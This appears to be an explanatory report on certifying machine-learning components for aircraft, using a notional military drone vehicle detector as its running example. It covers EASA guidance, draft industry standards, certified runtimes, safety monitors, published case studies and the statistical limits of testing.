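In ordinary software, a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet" can be traced to particular lines of code, but no group of weights in a machine learning model corresponds to "detect trucks at two kilometres". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name this lack of traceability among the main obstacles to certification. It also rules out reverse engineering as a substitute for a component's missing history.

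Test coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, also loses most of its value for neural networks. If a conventional program has one branch for altitudes below 500 feet and another for the rest, full coverage takes at least two tests, and a missing test shows up as unexecuted code. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications on every picture, so a single test can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A photograph of an empty field could give the drone detector full coverage without testing whether it can find a vehicle.

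The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that design and code reviews may provide little evidence about whether a learned component is safe. Mathematical proofs can sometimes establish that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but they are difficult to scale to large networks.

Frequent releases make certification more expensive. PyTorch publishes a new version every few months, and service history for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Under the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), moving an approved model to a newer version of its training framework reopens 15 objectives for the learning process and 11 for implementation, among others. Moving the model to a new onboard computer reopens the same 11 implementation objectives and several others, including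 configuration management, but none of the 15 for the learning process. A programme therefore has good reason to freeze its training tools, though it will then miss their security fixes.

### Guidance written for machine learning

EASA addresses the traceability problem with "learning assurance", which means planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Engineers specify the conditions in which the model will work, collect data that covers them, train the model, test it on separate data, and verify it again on the computer that will run it in flight. EASA's concept paper is guidance and not yet binding, and it is written for civil aviation, so a military programme would use it by choice.

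The paper covers pretrained models, including open-source ones. Before reusing one, an applicant should compare its original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones, and check its performance, licence and documentation. The applicant should also deactivate unneeded functions. For the drone, deleting the label "bicycle" is easy, but the internal features that recognise bicycles may also help to recognise trucks, so nobody can cleanly remove them.

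A company that uses a pretrained model unchanged still has to build its own test dataset to EASA's standard. It can rely on the publisher's documentation for several training objectives. If the documentation is inadequate, the company has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the training data or a record of the training environment.

The rules for fine-tuning, which EASA calls transfer learning, are less clear. The full set of learning objectives applies to the new training. The base model needs a functional analysis, deactivation of unused functions, and control of its version and documents. But the passage on transfer learning leaves unclear whether the data objectives also apply to the images used to train the base model. If they don't, a contractor could make an unacceptable model acceptable by fine-tuning it, even though most of its weights would barely change.

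The aviation industry's own standard is behind schedule. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

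According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for the two highest levels. Their outline of the draft includes requirements for how developers collect, prepare and divide data, which would presumably also apply to bought data. The outline has no separate process for a model somebody else trained.

The same paper reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft's emphasis on development processes and would prefer to evaluate the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. This would help a company whose base model has no known history, because the company can measure most of these properties itself. But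 the FAA also wants data covering the full range of valid inputs, which would be hard to collect for a camera used over a battlefield.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also announced a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate without a human present.

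Car companies can use ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262 to AI and addresses how far a company can trust its AI frameworks and tools. It also treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and labelling to maintenance, so a carmaker that bought labelled pictures would have to check them against its own safety requirements. A downloaded model is harder to fit into this scheme because the carmaker usually can't get the pictures used to train it.

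### Keeping the framework off the aircraft

Developers can avoid certifying PyTorch by using it only for training on the ground, then exporting the finished weights and running them on the aircraft with a much smaller program. EASA's preferred approach also limits reliance on the training environment. An unqualified tool is normally acceptable in aviation if people fully check its output, but nobody can fully check a trained model. Keeping PyTorch off the aircraft therefore does more to solve the problem of certifying its code than the problem of trusting the model it produced.

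**Certified runtimes.** A runtime, or inference engine, needs only the operations that the model uses, not the code for training, downloading files or handling dozens of model types. A version for safety-critical use typically reserves all its memory at the start and runs a fixed sequence of operations, so that engineers can calculate its longest possible running time. OpenVX, an open standard for computer vision, has a safety-critical version that separates preparing a model on a development machine from running it on the final device, so an aircraft needs to carry only the code for running it.

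**Generated code.** A tool can also turn the network into ordinary C code. For a simple unit with two inputs, the code calculates

*output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)*

where *w₁*, *w₂* and *b* are fixed numbers from training. The whole network becomes a long series of such calculations in loops of fixed length. ACETONE, a French research tool from 2022 cited in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), generates C code of this kind, and engineers can review it and analyse its timing with the methods they use for other flight software.

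The drone detector may need too much computation for a single processor core. An object detector with about 11 million weights can need 14 billion multiplications per picture, because it applies the same weights to many parts of the image. A core that did one billion a second would take 14 seconds per picture. The drone therefore needs a chip that does many multiplications at once, and the chip and its compiler also need certification evidence. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes an open-source design for such a chip and lists predictable timing, traceability and preservation of the model's behaviour among the certification requirements.

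Preserving behaviour is difficult because of rounding. Suppose the conversion to 8 bits rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, so that each error is at most 0.005. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, the worst possible error is

*1,000 × 0.005 = 5*

If the errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical error is only

*(0.01 / √12) × √1,000 ≈ 0.09*

The worst-case error bound is so large that it guarantees almost nothing, so engineers mostly run the original and converted versions on the same pictures and compare the results. This can show that the conversion did little harm on those pictures, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

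**A restricted ONNX profile.** ONNX is an open format for moving models between tools. It defines nearly 200 operations, some of which two programs can interpret differently. For example, when a detector enlarges an image, there are several conventions for aligning the old and new pixels, and a mismatch shifts the bounding boxes. An industry working group is developing a safety-related profile, a smaller set of operations with exact definitions. A certified runtime could reject any model that uses other operations. Conforming to the profile would not show that a model's weights are good, because the profile only defines how a program should calculate with them.

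Engineers can also surround the model with a safety monitor, which is conventional software that limits what the model can do. The model itself then does not need certification to a high level. For example, if each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre truck should be about 70 pixels long. The monitor can reject a 300-pixel object that the model labels a truck, and the programme can certify the monitor's few lines of code under DO-178C.

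Monitors are most useful when there is a safe alternative. If a network is steering an aircraft on a taxiway and the aircraft drifts from the centre line, a monitor can apply the brakes. For the drone, the safe alternative is to report nothing, so the monitor can block some false detections but can't recover a missed vehicle. It also can't tell a military truck from a civilian lorry of the same size.

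### Two published examples

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, chose an easy first case, a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. A mistake would have little effect on safety, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that specifies how one project can comply with the rules.

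Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle a neural network. The result is encouraging, but the FAA approved only a way of demonstrating compliance for one small, advisory function. Collins also had an older algorithm to compare the network with, which presumably made correct answers easy to obtain, but no such algorithm exists for finding camouflaged trucks.

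The second example is closer to the notional drone. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, fine-tuned a YOLOv8 detector to recognise military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. They assessed it against level D with a mixture of automated tests and human review, and combined the results into a score out of 100:

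| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

The paper calls 74.7 "moderate assurance" and concludes that the system meets the level D criteria. With random noise added to the test pictures, 79% of the detector's reports were correct and it found 75% of the objects. The paper describes the loss of performance as minimal but doesn't give the corresponding figures for clean pictures.

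In a weighted score, good results in one area can hide a failure in another. If quality assurance had scored zero, the total would still have been 64.2, enough for "limited assurance". Under DO-178C, by contrast, a company can't make up for an unmet objective by doing better on the others.

The score hardly covers provenance. The fine-tuning images came from a public dataset on Roboflow, a website for sharing computer vision data. Sridhar and colleagues checked the dataset for balance, outliers and label accuracy, but the score has no entry for who took or labelled the images, or for the origin of the base weights. Their triggers for recertification include a drop in accuracy and a change of more than 30% in the data distribution or model architecture. Swapping in different base weights with the same architecture and similar accuracy might not trigger recertification.

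Level D is a questionable choice for a military detector because DO-178C levels reflect the danger to the aircraft and the people on board. Mislabelling a school bus as a troop carrier doesn't endanger the aircraft, so the detector can get a low level even if the error leads someone to fire at the bus. A weapons programme needs a separate assessment of harm on the ground, which may call for much stronger evidence.

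### Whether testing can replace development history

The argument for relying on tests is that a detector's history is only indirect evidence of its quality, which doesn't always match the care taken in building it. If the programme can measure how the finished detector behaves, it may not need to know how it was made. The FAA leans this way, and the argument is convincing for modest safety targets.

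For strict targets, the difficulty is the amount of testing. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

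*p ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the programme can thus be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Hours of operation work the same way if failures occur at a constant rate. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures of large aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. Here is how long 100 drones would take to demonstrate various rates if each flew 1,000 hours a year:

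| Target failure rate | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 300 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Installing a new model would restart the count, unless the programme could show that the old results still applied.

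Simulation can easily add test hours, but they count only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause real failures. The trials also have to be independent. A camera that films one truck at 30 frames a second collects 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds, but these are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because a detector that finds the truck in the first frame will probably find it in the next.

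The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in 1993. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is only one half:

*∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2*

Here λ is the failure rate, and the integrals run from zero to infinity. A thousand hours without failure would therefore justify only even odds of completing the next thousand without one. To be much more confident, the assessor needs other reasons to expect a low failure rate, and a good development record is meant to provide them.

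Analysis of a simple program can often make up for a missing development history. Engineers may be able to show, by reading and analysing the code, that a 50-line monitor has no path to a dangerous output. The history of a trained model is weaker evidence of safety than the history of code, because even a full account of the model's data and training doesn't let anyone predict its rare mistakes. Only for this reason does a missing history matter less for a model than for code.

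The 3/*n* calculation also assumes that future pictures will resemble the test pictures. This may not hold if the weather or terrain changes, or if an enemy uses new camouflage or a backdoor trigger. Reviewers can anticipate some of these changes from the development history, as with the detector trained only on summer pictures.

Testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for history if the detector only suggests vehicles to an operator who has time to check them, and if a failure rate of one in several thousand hours is tolerable. But if operators approve nearly everything the detector reports, they will catch few of its errors. The programme should then set a much stricter target, and a few years of test flights can't show that the detector meets it.
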